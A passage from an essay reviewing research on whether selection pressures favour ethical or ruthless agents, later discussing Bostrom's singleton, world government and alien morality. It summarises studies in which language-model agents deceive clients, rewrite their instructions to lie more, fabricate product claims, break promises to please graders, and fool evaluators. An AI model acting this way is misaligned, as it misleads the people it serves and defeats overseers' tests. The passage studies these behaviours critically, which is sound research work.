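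Other set-ups produce different results. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that Willis and colleagues later simulated hundreds of agents that learn from each other and found that newer models made societies worse off. Knowing which company made a model also doesn't reliably predict how cooperative it will be. OpenAI's model was the least cooperative of the three that Vallinder and Hughes tested, but the most cooperative of Zúñiga Bolívar's four.

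### Traits that pass the test

Besides selecting through markets, AI developers test models and build on the ones that pass. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates this process without language models. Each simulated AI has a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for how good it makes the AI look on an alignment test and another for how much good it does in the world. The test checks whether the AI behaves as its developers want. A deceptive belief makes the AI look good on the test but does harm. AIs with higher test scores leave more copies of themselves.

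If the two numbers are unrelated, a quarter of beliefs are deceptive at the start, and selection raises this to about 35%. If they match perfectly, no belief is deceptive. With a fairly strong correlation of 0.8, about 10% of beliefs start out deceptive, and the final share varies from run to run.

In a second version, Eicher drew beliefs from a beneficial group, a nearly neutral group and a deceptive group. The beneficial and deceptive groups scored equally well on the test. When 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive group, about 32% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive. Part of this increase occurs because the test removes neutral beliefs, which raises the share of all the others. If 45% of beliefs were beneficial, 45% neutral and 10% deceptive, removing all the neutral ones would raise the deceptive share to 18%. The rest of the increase may be partly due to how Eicher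 counts deceptive beliefs. He includes any harmful belief that looks good, even if it came from the neutral group, so the starting population was probably more than 10% deceptive.

Eicher also tried remedies for deception. Using a test that got steadily better at telling good beliefs from harmful ones reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but lowered the AIs' scores. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs didn't help by itself, and the AIs did less good. When Eicher combined both measures with random mutations, the deceptive share fell by 8.7 points and scores held steady. These numbers depend on assumptions that Eicher chose, such as beliefs that don't affect each other, so they can't be used to estimate how common deception would be among real models.

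### Bidders that rewrote their own instructions

Suppose a shop owner wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One developer would do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days. Another needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can honestly promise to meet both limits.

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents bid against each other for 50 jobs. GPT-4o played the client, who saw only what the bidders wrote and could not check it. Another copy of GPT-4o compared the bids with the bidders' true abilities and counted false claims. After a session, one of the bidders reviewed the result and rewrote its own instructions.

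Bidders became less honest after the revision, even without permission to deceive. The share of their turns containing a falsehood rose from 36–64%, depending on the model, to 48–78%, and their win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%. In a follow-up where agents had permission to deceive, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reflections showed that it deliberately chose to do so in 80% of turns, so most of its false claims were intentional.

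Ying and colleagues' experiment can't establish their conclusion that deception is evolutionarily stable. To test stability, they would have had to introduce a few honest agents into a population of deceivers and see whether honesty spread, but they only had one bidder revise its instructions once. Before any revision, every model also made at least one false claim in 84% or more of its sessions, so honesty had little room to decline.

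The rise in win rates is also hard to interpret. The starting rates are the same as those from a test with a single round of proposals, in which the two bidders together won fewer than one contract in five, even though the client was told to name a winner.

The follow-up also included bidders that Ying and colleagues told not to lie, because getting caught would ruin their reputation. Some did very well, and Gemini won every contract. But they still lied, though in only about 40% of their turns, and Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for bidders without such advice. Ying and colleagues attribute the higher number to the extra persuasion that honesty requires, although by their own definition it counts deceptive claims. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how an honest bidder would have done.

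Instructions that encouraged deception also worked better on nine new jobs. Qwen won every contract with them, compared with two-thirds with the advice not to lie. A likely reason is that a liar can promise whatever the client asks for, while an honest bidder has to base its argument on what it can do. This advantage should shrink if clients can check claims or refuse to pay for late work.

### Training on what an audience likes

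In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), named after Alexander's Moloch, selection acts on a model's habits. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. A model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. Training then made the model more likely to write like the winning version. One training method also taught it to predict the readers' comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

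According to the paper's summary, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

The reported gains are percentage points above an even split with the untrained model, so 6.3% more sales means winning 56.3% of the contests. The increases in dishonesty are relative, and most start from low rates. The summary also combines results from different training runs. The 6.3% and the 14.0% come from different training methods, and the election gain comes from Llama while the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen. The table below uses only the method with readers' comments, so each row describes a single trained model.

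| Task | Model | Gain over untrained model (points) | Texts with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In the sales rows, "false claims" means misleading marketing. In the others, it means numbers that don't appear in the source. The share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose by about three in a thousand, which is too small to be sure of, because when El and Zou ran their automatic checker three times on the untrained model's pitches, it flagged between 1.8% and 2.5% of them. Qwen's increase on social media is much too large for this variation to explain. But Llama's posts became more popular while containing fewer invented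 numbers, so success with an audience doesn't always require more dishonesty.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies. Across all models, methods and kinds of harm, 18 of 20 measurements rose with the biographical readers, but only 13 of 20 rose with the demographic ones. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric increased with both audiences.

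In one example, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone. The readers may simply have liked specific details, without asking for false ones, and a model that runs out of true details can invent some. Honesty would then be lost as a correlated trait, much as accuracy was in the market that charged for length. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons, but they did not have to use the product.

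### A promise and a grader

El and Zou's results do not show whether training weakened a constraint or the models never had one. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues came closer to testing a constraint directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). In one part of their study, they gave o3 a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest with its supervisor.

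One copy of the model learned from invented documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. A model with a firm constraint would keep its promise in both cases, while an obedient model would keep it only when the leaders wanted honesty.

A version from late in o3's training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the model's belief about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

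An examiner who saw only the second copy of the late version would have found that the model kept its promise 91% of the time, even though it believed its leaders wanted the task done.

The test has some limits. It compared only two stages of a training run that included no safety training. The documents also mentioned honesty so often that they seem to have made the models more honest in general. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level.

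Højmark and colleagues also compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to cheat on coding tests. What the cheating version believed graders wanted shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. Learning one kind of cheating may therefore also teach a model a more general habit of pleasing the grader.

### Agents that can read each other's programs

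Danielson's programs could inspect each other's rules, and his reciprocal cooperators did better than defectors. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tried something similar with programs written by a language model, Kimi K2. Each program received its opponent's code before playing. The agents played ten matches, and after each one they could study the opponent's program and write a new one.

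The experiment matched agents under a moral constraint against otherwise similar agents without one. Some agents had instructions to maximise their score, others had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group could deceive wherever it helped.

They played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect coins, each belonging to one of them. Taking the other player's coin earns 1 point and makes the other player lose 2, so leaving it alone is like giving up 1 point to give the other player 2 in a donation game.

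Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used replicator dynamics to work out from the average scores which type of agent would spread. In the Coin Game, plain maximisers took over from every starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of constrained agents and a population of deceivers were both stable, so the outcome depended on which type was common at the start.

The constraint was therefore a handicap in the Coin Game but not necessarily in the prisoner's dilemma. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest this is because strategies like tit for tat are simple to write and protect cooperators well there. In the Coin Game, a program has to plan its moves on a grid as well as deal with an opponent who may be stealing coins. If they are right, constrained agents do badly where defending themselves is difficult, and better programmers might overcome the problem.

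Access to the code helped less than one might expect. Programs analysed their opponent's code mostly in the first match, and later programs relied more on how the opponent had played. In a separate test, models read the code of 239 strategies and predicted whether each would keep cooperating with an unconditional cooperator. Even the best model was right only 88% of the time.

The evolutionary result is a calculation from the scores of one model's programs in two-player games, and no population of agents evolved. The constraint was only a line in the instructions. Ying and colleagues' bidders rewrote their instructions, but nobody tested whether these agents would have kept to the constraint if they could have done the same.

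### What the experiments rewarded

| Study | What was rewarded | Who could detect bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | correct answers or short ones | the first market fined every mistake; the second ignored them |
| Vallinder and Hughes | resources at the end of a generation | donors had information about past behaviour |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | points in a repeated game | players saw each other's moves |
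| Eicher | scores on an alignment test | the test, to varying degrees |
| Ying and colleagues | winning a contract | nobody who chose the winner |
| El and Zou | readers' preferences | nobody who chose the winner |
| Højmark and colleagues | high scores from graders during training | the promise test varied what the model believed graders wanted |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | points in two games | opponents could read the code |

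Cooperation and accuracy mostly did well where someone could see how an agent had behaved and respond to it, while false claims mostly increased where the judge saw only the agent's own words. This fits the models of reputation and commitment, in which good behaviour helps an agent only if others can recognise it. The pattern has exceptions, such as the GPT-4o groups and the Coin Game, and the studies differ in so many ways that detection may not explain it. Only Eicher varied how well the selector could recognise harm while keeping the rest of the set-up the same, in a simulation without language models.

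Most of these studies also measured behaviour that a values-free optimiser could produce. An agent may donate to build a good reputation, or answer correctly because it was prompted to check its work. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner compared agents with and without a constraint, but they imposed the constraint through instructions. Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model would keep a promise against its supposed interests, and found that the late version of o3 usually would not. But a model without safety training may never have had a firm constraint to lose.

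A more direct test would mix agents that refuse to lie, even when lying would benefit them, with agents that lie whenever it helps, and let them compete for many generations. Researchers could vary how often customers catch lies to find the point at which refusing to lie stops being a handicap.

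## What could keep moral agents from being displaced?

Even if ruthless agents would win an open competition, people might be able to change the competition. Bostrom suggests they could either stop ruthless types from arising or change what society rewards so that the agents worth preserving are also the ones that spread.

Copying errors need not create new types of agent. A program can check that a copy is identical to the original before running it, and engineers could encrypt a self-copying machine's instructions so that almost any random change would break the machine. But agents also change when they learn, gain new abilities or combine parts of different minds, and it may be impossible to predict how this affects their values. Preventing all such changes might require banning experiment and self-improvement altogether. Even a ban would come too late, because some people alive today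 would gladly give up leisure and make many copies of themselves if they could. Bostrom finds no practical and ethical way to remove these people from the population, so he gives prevention only a supporting role, such as laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

He also suggests "safety pacts", in which an agent gives a trusted copy of itself the power to reverse a change the original would not have wanted. With such a pact, Gandhi could take Nick Land's pill and leave the copy to undo any damage to his values. The pact would fail if the improved Gandhi could outwit the copy.

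### Why a single country can't do it

Laws, taxes and customs already affect which types of agent do well. In Bostrom's example, a government taxes the outsourcing of mental work and subsidises minds that still do things for their own sake. It only has to keep values-free agents from taking over the resources that agents with values live on. It needn't get rid of them all, since many could be useful, as other species are to people.

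Bostrom doubts that a free market would protect those other agents. Stronger rivals might rob them, either openly or by influencing governments. Some of their descendants would lose the old values, and their population would shrink unless as many outsiders adopted those values. People who want such agents to exist in the distant future might also each leave others to pay for it.

However, a country that adopts the tax will usually grow more slowly. Suppose two countries start out equally rich. In one, everybody reinvests everything, and wealth grows at 3% a year. The other taxes its fast growers enough to keep its slow growers level with them, so everyone's wealth grows at 2.5%. The tax works within that country, but after 500 years the country owns about 8% of the two countries' combined wealth. Its leaders might foresee this and drop the tax long before then.

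Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" could control evolution in the long run. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, so it has no outside competitor that could overtake it. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a stable alliance. Bostrom also counts a widely shared moral code, if the code includes a way to enforce itself.

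### Government, agreement or distance

Assadi describes three conditions that could each, in principle, stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, and a strong advantage for defence over attack.

A world government could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. No state has ever ruled the whole world, though, and such a government would have to last. One that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can still support life.

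Independent powers sometimes cooperate without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing by limiting licences and dividing the water into numbered spots. Each fisher drew a spot by lot and moved to the next one each day, and the fishers enforced the system themselves. Countries likewise agreed to limit CFCs, which damage the ozone layer.

Agreements are harder when one side can use its gains to demand more. Two countries that agree one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war could divide the disputed land accordingly, but the favoured country would then be stronger and might come back for the rest. As possible remedies, Assadi mentions large deposits that countries would lose by breaking the treaty, or jointly built robots to enforce it. Joint engineering has its own dangers. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write innocent-looking code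 that would cheat in a nuclear disarmament inspection. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons while keeping them.

If defence were much easier than attack, agreement would be unnecessary, because a group could ignore its rivals and still survive. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands had no farmers to compete with before ships could reach them. The expansion of the universe may isolate groups of galaxies in a similar way, but only after tens of billions of years. Until then, a group, like Shulman's colonists, would have to compete as hard as everyone else and put off its other aims.

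If competition is certain to decide the future when all three conditions fail, the probability that it does so is at least the probability that all three fail. Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance of holding, even if the others have failed, should put the probability that competition decides the future at 12.5% or more. To put it below 1%, they would have to give each condition about a 79% chance. Assadi doesn't argue for a particular number, only that dismissing the possibility takes a lot of confidence.

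### Farms that refuse to trade with the selfish

AI agents might also police each other, as the fishers did. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) asks whether such policing could protect people who no longer control anything.

In Chassang's model, half the farms grow barley and half grow hops. Farms meet in pairs, one of each kind, and if both agree to trade, each gets one unit of beer. A farm can send some of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. Some farms die, and the survivors take over the dead farms in proportion to what they invested. Humans give nothing in return, so every unit a farm sends them slows its growth. This makes the problem harder than Darwin's, since a tribe of generous farms doesn't outgrow a tribe of selfish ones.

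Suppose generous farms send half of their beer to humans. Simple altruists trade with everyone, so they invest 0.5 per round while selfish farms invest 1. If 10% of farms are selfish, about 18% of the new farms will be selfish, and that share keeps rising until the altruists are gone.

Farms can see each other's principles before they trade, so generous farms could refuse to deal with selfish ones. A lone selfish farm would then get nothing. But the farms that refuse have the same weakness as Danielson's conditional cooperators. Generous farms that trade with everybody can spread among them by chance and let selfish farms back in. Farms could also refuse to trade with anyone who trades with selfish farms, but the same problem would recur because a farm can drop that rule too without losing anything.

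Chassang's solution resembles punishing those who fail to punish. A "norm enforcer" refuses to trade with any farm that lacks even one of its rules, including the rule to refuse such trades. In a very large population of norm enforcers, no small group of mutants can spread.

Real populations are finite, and mutants keep appearing. Norm enforcers and selfish farms can trade only with their own type, so how much each can invest depends on how common it is. Selfish farms gain the advantage once they reach a third of the population, while enforcers need two-thirds. In a population of ten farms, a single selfish mutant takes over from enforcers about 2.6% of the time, but a single enforcer takes over from selfish farms only about 0.005% of the time. If mutations are very rare, the population therefore consists of enforcers only about 0.2% of the time, and even less if there are more farms.

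A "pragmatic" norm enforcer avoids this trap by behaving selfishly while its type is rare, trading with anyone and sending humans nothing. When its type becomes a majority, it stops trading with other types, and when the majority is large enough, it starts to share with humans. The table shows what each farm invests if pragmatic farms begin to refuse outsiders at 50% of the population, begin to share at two-thirds, and send half of their beer to humans by 90%.

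| Selfish share of population | Strict enforcer | Selfish farm among strict enforcers | Pragmatic enforcer | Selfish farm among pragmatic enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Pragmatic enforcers never do worse than selfish farms, and they do better once they are a majority. Chassang proves that if mutations are very rare, pragmatic enforcers are in complete control of a population with these two types at least half the time.

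Humans get nothing while pragmatic farms are outnumbered, so this is strategy-stealing again, with the farms postponing generosity until it is safe. It is not strictly a moral constraint, because a farm suspends its principle whenever following it becomes too great a handicap. Chassang replies that a principle can survive better this way than if its followers keep to it unconditionally and die out.

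### What the AI farmers did

Chassang also ran the game with AI agents. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds, following a short written constitution for each farm. In every round, 40 farms changed hands and inherited their new owners' constitutions. The model also revised each constitution after every round, and a quarter of the farms had one principle rewritten from scratch. Chassang ran the game ten times with each type of constitution.

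| Starting constitution | Beer sent to humans, share of total | Beer sent to humans, units | Trades agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Refuses selfish partners | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Strict norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

Strict norm enforcers sent humans a larger share than farms that only refused selfish partners, but hardly any more beer, because they turned down so many trades that total production fell. Pragmatic enforcers sent both the largest share and the most beer. Their constitution was more lenient than the theory, with instructions to send humans 30% even when a partner was selfish.

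Generosity declined under all four constitutions. In the last 20 rounds, farms that started with any of the first three sent humans only about 6% of their beer. Their promises became weaker or conditional, or gave way to notes about which seeds grew best, but the farms rarely turned purely selfish all at once. Some of this may come from the way the model rewrites text rather than from selection.

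The pragmatic farms may also have led for a simpler reason. Their constitution mentioned giving to humans in three lines, compared with two for each of the other enforcers and one for the altruists, and a principle that appears in more places is harder to lose by accident.

Chassang's remedy works only if farms can see the principles their partners actually follow. If a selfish farm could display a generous constitution, it would get the enforcers' trade and keep all its beer. The remedy also requires many independent producers, because a company that grew its own barley and hops would be unaffected if others refused to trade with it.

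### When AI needs people

In Chassang's model, humans have nothing to offer, but real AI systems still depend on people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines whether this dependence could make helpful behaviour an advantage.

In one model, copies of an AI sometimes all fail together, for example because they run on the same infrastructure, and people can restore them. Helping people uses some of a copy's resources in normal times. If people restore every copy alike, selection never favours helping, even if helpful copies make humanity richer, because unhelpful lineages share the benefit without giving anything up. Selection can favour helping only if people favour the copies that helped them when deciding which to restore.

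Suppose all copies of an AI fail together in 2% of generations, where a generation is one cycle of training and deployment. Helping takes 10% of a copy's resources, and people restore all helpful copies and no others. If the AI can't restore itself, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one in which 20% of the copies help. These copies insure the lineage against failure, since without any helpers it would die out the first time its copies failed.

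This share falls to about 10% if the AI can restore itself a tenth as well as people can restore it, and to zero if it can do so about a fifth as well. Even if the AI can't restore itself at all, selection favours any helping only if people correctly decide which copies to restore more than about 86% of the time. Rewarding copies in normal times would have a larger effect. If people judge correctly 90% of the time, rewards of at least 12.5% of the copies' normal output would make selection favour helping all of the time.

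Lo and Zhao expect such conditions to weaken. AI systems may learn to repair themselves. As their number grows, people may also have less capacity to repair each one. Checking which systems deserve help takes effort but benefits everyone, so people have a reason to leave it to others.

Selection may also favour AI that helps people, but too little for humanity to survive. In 52% of one set of 1,000 simulations, which differed only in when failures happened, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations to sustain human growth. That figure depends on numbers that Lo and Zhao chose, but it shows that luck can decide the outcome. In their model, an AI that can't recover without people can't drive the human population to zero, because its own population collapses first.

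People can also penalise systems they judge unhelpful, but a harsher penalty isn't always better. Suppose that helping reduces a copy's growth by 10%, that fooling the evaluators reduces it by 15% and always works, and that evaluators misjudge other copies 10% of the time. The table shows how fast each type grows relative to an unhelpful copy that nobody penalises.

| Penalty for copies judged unhelpful | Helpful | Openly unhelpful | Fools the evaluators |
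|---|---|---|---|
| lose 5% of growth | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| lose 20% of growth | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| lose everything | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

The mild penalty does not deter unhelpful copies, while the harshest makes deception the best strategy because it also destroys helpful copies that evaluators misjudge. Lo and Zhao reach the same general conclusion, and also find that good behaviour established under human control gradually erodes once that control ends, unless people still reward it in some other way.

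### Scruples learned from experience

Good behaviour might erode more slowly if an AI had learned it from long experience. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) study agents that must sometimes choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct.

In the simplest example, finishing the task is the only way to leave copies in 80% of generations, and keeping the rule is the only way in the other 20%. All copies of an agent face the same situation, so a lineage that always finishes the task dies out the first time leaving copies requires keeping the rule. The lineage that grows fastest finishes the task 80% of the time and keeps the rule 20% of the time, although a single copy would succeed more often by always finishing the task.

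An agent that keeps a rule only a fifth of the time is weakly constrained by it. But selection can also favour a firm constraint. If the people who decide which agents get copied never reward breaking a rule in a certain situation, the fastest-growing lineage never breaks it there.

Brennan and colleagues compare two ways to build such an agent. In the first, the agent gives fixed weights to the task and the rule. If the task has any positive weight, a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule, even where people never reward breaking it. In the second, the agent learns from how often people have rewarded each choice. With enough experience, its choices come to match what people reward, a process the paper calls socialisation.

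Later training can undo socialisation. Suppose an agent simply counts rewards, and has seen 900 for keeping a rule and 100 for breaking it, so it breaks the rule 10% of the time. After 100 rounds of training that reward only the task, its violations nearly double, to 18%. The agent can still seem to have mostly kept the lesson when it has already become unreliable. After 800 rounds, it breaks the rule half of the time. An agent with ten times as much experience would take 8,000 rounds to reach that point, while one that remembered only its last 500 rewards would forget the rule completely after 500 such rounds.

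Brennan and colleagues therefore also consider built-in prohibitions, which later experience can't weaken. These are useful when a single violation would be disastrous, but experience can't correct a mistaken one. The paper's experiments used small neural networks, so they don't establish that language models learn in the same way. An agent that learns whatever its surroundings reward will also learn cruelty if cruelty is rewarded.

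### Reputation for AI merchants

Markets could reward honesty directly, but a platform usually can't check whether sellers are telling the truth. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested a penalty based only on complaints. AI merchants wrote listings for real products and competed for customers. Even when the merchants were instructed to be honest, 63–80% of the claims they added were false.

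A penalty for every complaint would hurt honest sellers, because some satisfied customers complain by mistake. Under a strong penalty of this kind, honest sellers kept only 91% of their sales. Yang and colleagues instead penalised only complaints above a threshold, set slightly higher than the usual rate of mistaken ones. They also made the penalty heavier for sellers with good reputations, because buyers check trusted sellers less carefully. Honest sellers then kept all their sales, while dishonest ones lost customers.

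The penalty alone barely changed how much the merchants lied. Their behaviour changed only when each drop in their score triggered a short note suggesting that they reconsider whatever had caused it. When they also remembered this lesson, fabrication fell by about 60 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. Generic notes at the same moments had no effect.

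Merchants that got the note but had no memory of it went back to lying when their reputations recovered, as agents would if they calculated well but had no conscience. An agent that calculated perfectly would lie as much as it could without triggering the penalty. Yang and colleagues calculate that about 2% of its added claims could be false, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common.

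The merchants in this experiment didn't reproduce. If sales had determined which merchants left copies, the penalty might have spread honesty without any merchant learning from it, provided that lying lost merchants more sales than it gained them. The method protects only buyers who eventually notice the lie and can complain.

### The dangers of limiting competition

Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require strong limits on competition, at least to keep power maximisers from arising or growing, but he finds the idea frightening. The limits might include bans on creating certain kinds of agent and restrictions on reproduction, space travel or military power. He compares imposing them to what Cronus did in Greek myth, eating his children after a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Anyone strong enough to stop every dangerous newcomer could also stop harmless ones, and would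 decide which newcomers counted as dangerous.

Competition also limits bad rulers. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a totalitarian world state could be unusually stable. Its elites would have no free country to compare their own with, and the state could stagnate without falling behind any other. Even a well-meaning world government might decay without rivals, as monopolies often do. Bostrom answers that a singleton could allow novelty and intervene only when something became dangerous, but it would have to keep its power indefinitely to do so. He accepts that trying to create one could increase the risk of permanent, worldwide oppression.

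Spreading the power among many agents doesn't remove this danger, because enforcement can stabilise bad rules as well as good ones. For example, norm enforcers could just as easily starve any farm that refused to send its beer to a dictator.

Narrower limits would leave less room for abuse. One member of Carlsmith's audience suggested tolerating every set of values except power maximising. Carlsmith thought this might help, but only after people had checked the other ways in which ruthless agents could have an advantage. Even a narrow ban would require someone to find out what agents really want, and a power maximiser would have a strong reason to hide it.

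## Would other evolved intelligences have scruples like ours?

If scruples exist because they help those who have them compete, other intelligent species should have some too. Their scruples would resemble ours more closely the more human morality comes from problems that every social species faces, rather than from the particular history of our ape ancestors.

### Darwin's bees

Darwin expected any intelligent social animal to have a conscience, but not every conscience to demand the same things. He reasoned that an urge such as hunger is strong but brief, and an animal that has eaten can hardly recall it, while the urge to stay with its companions and help them is always present. An animal that abandons a companion to get food, and is clever enough to remember this later, will feel bad because its hunger has gone but its social urge is still unsatisfied. Once a species has language, the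 community can also tell its members how to behave, and habit strengthens the lesson.

This explanation works whatever behaviour the social urge prompts. Darwin gave the extreme example of humans raised under exactly the same conditions as hive bees. Unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

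The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that a superior bee would surely look for a milder way to limit the population. Darwin doubted this, since many human societies had killed infant girls. The writer Frances Power Cobbe objected that Darwin's theory would reverse the principles of social duty. Darwin answered that the bees had acquired their instincts for the good of the community.

That answer makes the bees seem less alien. Male bees do no work and eat honey that the hive needs for the winter, so workers help the hive by getting rid of them. Intelligent bees and people might agree that individuals should sometimes die for the group but disagree completely about which ones.

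### Termites and Andromedans

In *Comparative Social Theory* (1979), the insect specialist Edward O. Wilson wrote a speech for an imaginary termite scholar whose ancestors had grown to ten kilograms, evolved large brains and learned to write in scent. The termite considers its moral rules mostly self-evident and universal. They include the love of darkness, the sanctity of the caste system and the wickedness of workers that reproduce. The termite also believes that personal rights are evil and that the sick should let others eat them, because "it is more blessed to be eaten than to eat". People also find their own deepest moral rules self-evident, and the speech is a warning that this feeling is not evidence that other species would share them.

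The philosopher Michael Ruse raised the same issue in the title of a 1985 chapter, *Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?* He later told Sommers, in *An Interview with Michael Ruse*, that he thinks rape is wrong within the human moral system, partly because of human biology. He doubts that people would have the concept of rape if women came into heat, as many female mammals do.

This example is less convincing than the termite one. Females that come into heat often still refuse particular males, and a female that can't choose may have weaker offspring. An intelligent species whose females came into heat could therefore have a reason to object to forced mating, even if its other sexual rules were unlike ours.

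Ruse and Wilson (1986), in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, argued more generally that ethics is likely to differ between intelligent species. Their best evidence is that the moral rule against incest seems to come from a quirk of human development. Children who live closely together until the age of about six rarely desire each other as adults. This happened even among unrelated children in Israeli kibbutzim, so it does not depend on knowing who is a relative. The quirk prevents inbreeding, which harms offspring, and people feel that incest is wrong even if they know nothing about genetics. A species without this quirk would have different feelings. Ruse and Wilson thought it easy to imagine aliens who considered cannibalism, incest or killing one's parents highly moral.

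It may be too easy to imagine aliens whose morals differ from ours. Kracher (2006), in *Meta-Humans and Metanoia*, argues that imaginary aliens bear on human morality only if they could exist in a universe like ours and we know enough about their lives to understand their choices. Some forms of killing one's parents pass this test. The young of certain spiders eat their mother, and she leaves more descendants as a result. But a species that killed its parents before they had taught their young anything could hardly build up a culture. To do so, its members would have to wait, and would probably need a strong rule against killing parents too early.

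Kracher also applies his test to the novels of C. S. Lewis, which feature aliens untouched by original sin, and concludes that evolution in our universe could not have produced such aliens. His conclusion fits Darwin's account, in which an animal has a conscience only because other urges compete with its social ones.

The historian Richards (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, accepts that human morality evolved but argues that a fundamentally different moral system is impossible, and that we can't coherently imagine one. Part of the disagreement with Ruse and Wilson may be about the word "moral". If aliens felt bound by rules that had nothing to do with helping or harming anyone, they would not have scruples like ours, but Richards could say they had no morality, while Ruse and Wilson could say they had a strange one.

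### Cooperation keeps evolving

The donation game is not specific to people, and the same mechanisms can produce cooperation among termites, humans and programs. If these mechanisms explain why humans have scruples, a species on another planet could have developed similar ones.

On Earth, cooperation has evolved independently many times. Darwin described pelicans that fish together, wolves that hunt in packs, and baboons that together turn over a heavy stone and share the insects underneath. Termites and bees evolved colonies separately. Even Wilson, who invented the termite moralist, saw enough similarity in the social behaviour of unrelated animals to hope for general laws.

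Ruse's own examples also give some support to convergence. He told Sommers that dogs may have more of a moral sense than orangutans, our much closer relatives, because dogs are social and orangutans mostly are not. His evidence was mainly that his dog looked guilty after wetting the carpet and his ferrets never did. This is weak evidence, since a guilty look may just be a reaction to an annoyed owner, but it is the right kind of comparison. If conscience depends on social life rather than ancestry, an intelligent alien is more likely to have one.

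Millidge thinks many human values have such general origins. Friends help each other through bad times, curiosity leads animals to explore, and anger leads them to punish cheats. He sees versions of these drives in many other mammals and thinks societies of AI systems might evolve them too. One reader answered that evolution could have solved the same problems with social instincts as different from ours "as a crab leg is from a mouse leg".

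Cooperation does not require scruples. Termites cooperate better than people do, presumably without ever having to resist a temptation to desert. Cooperation has evolved many times, but humans are the only clear example of a species whose members can work out when cheating would benefit them and often refuse to cheat.

Wilson considered one reason why other intelligent species might have moralities like ours. Perhaps a species can develop an advanced culture only if it communicates mainly by sight and sound, has a brain of at least ten billion neurons, and lives in groups more like those of mammals than those of insects. All civilisations would then be roughly human, and their moralities might be too. Wilson very much doubted this, and he gave no evidence that these conditions are necessary.

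### Sixty societies, one species

The broadest evidence for a common morality comes from anthropology. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse (2019) used game theory to derive seven kinds of behaviour that solve recurring problems of cooperation: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting other people's property. They then searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for passages that judged such behaviour good or bad.

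The behaviour was recorded as good in 961 of 962 cases. The exception came from Chuuk, an island group in Micronesia, where openly stealing from others could be admirable because it showed that the thief was not afraid of them. Even there, one of the seven behaviours, bravery, overrode another.

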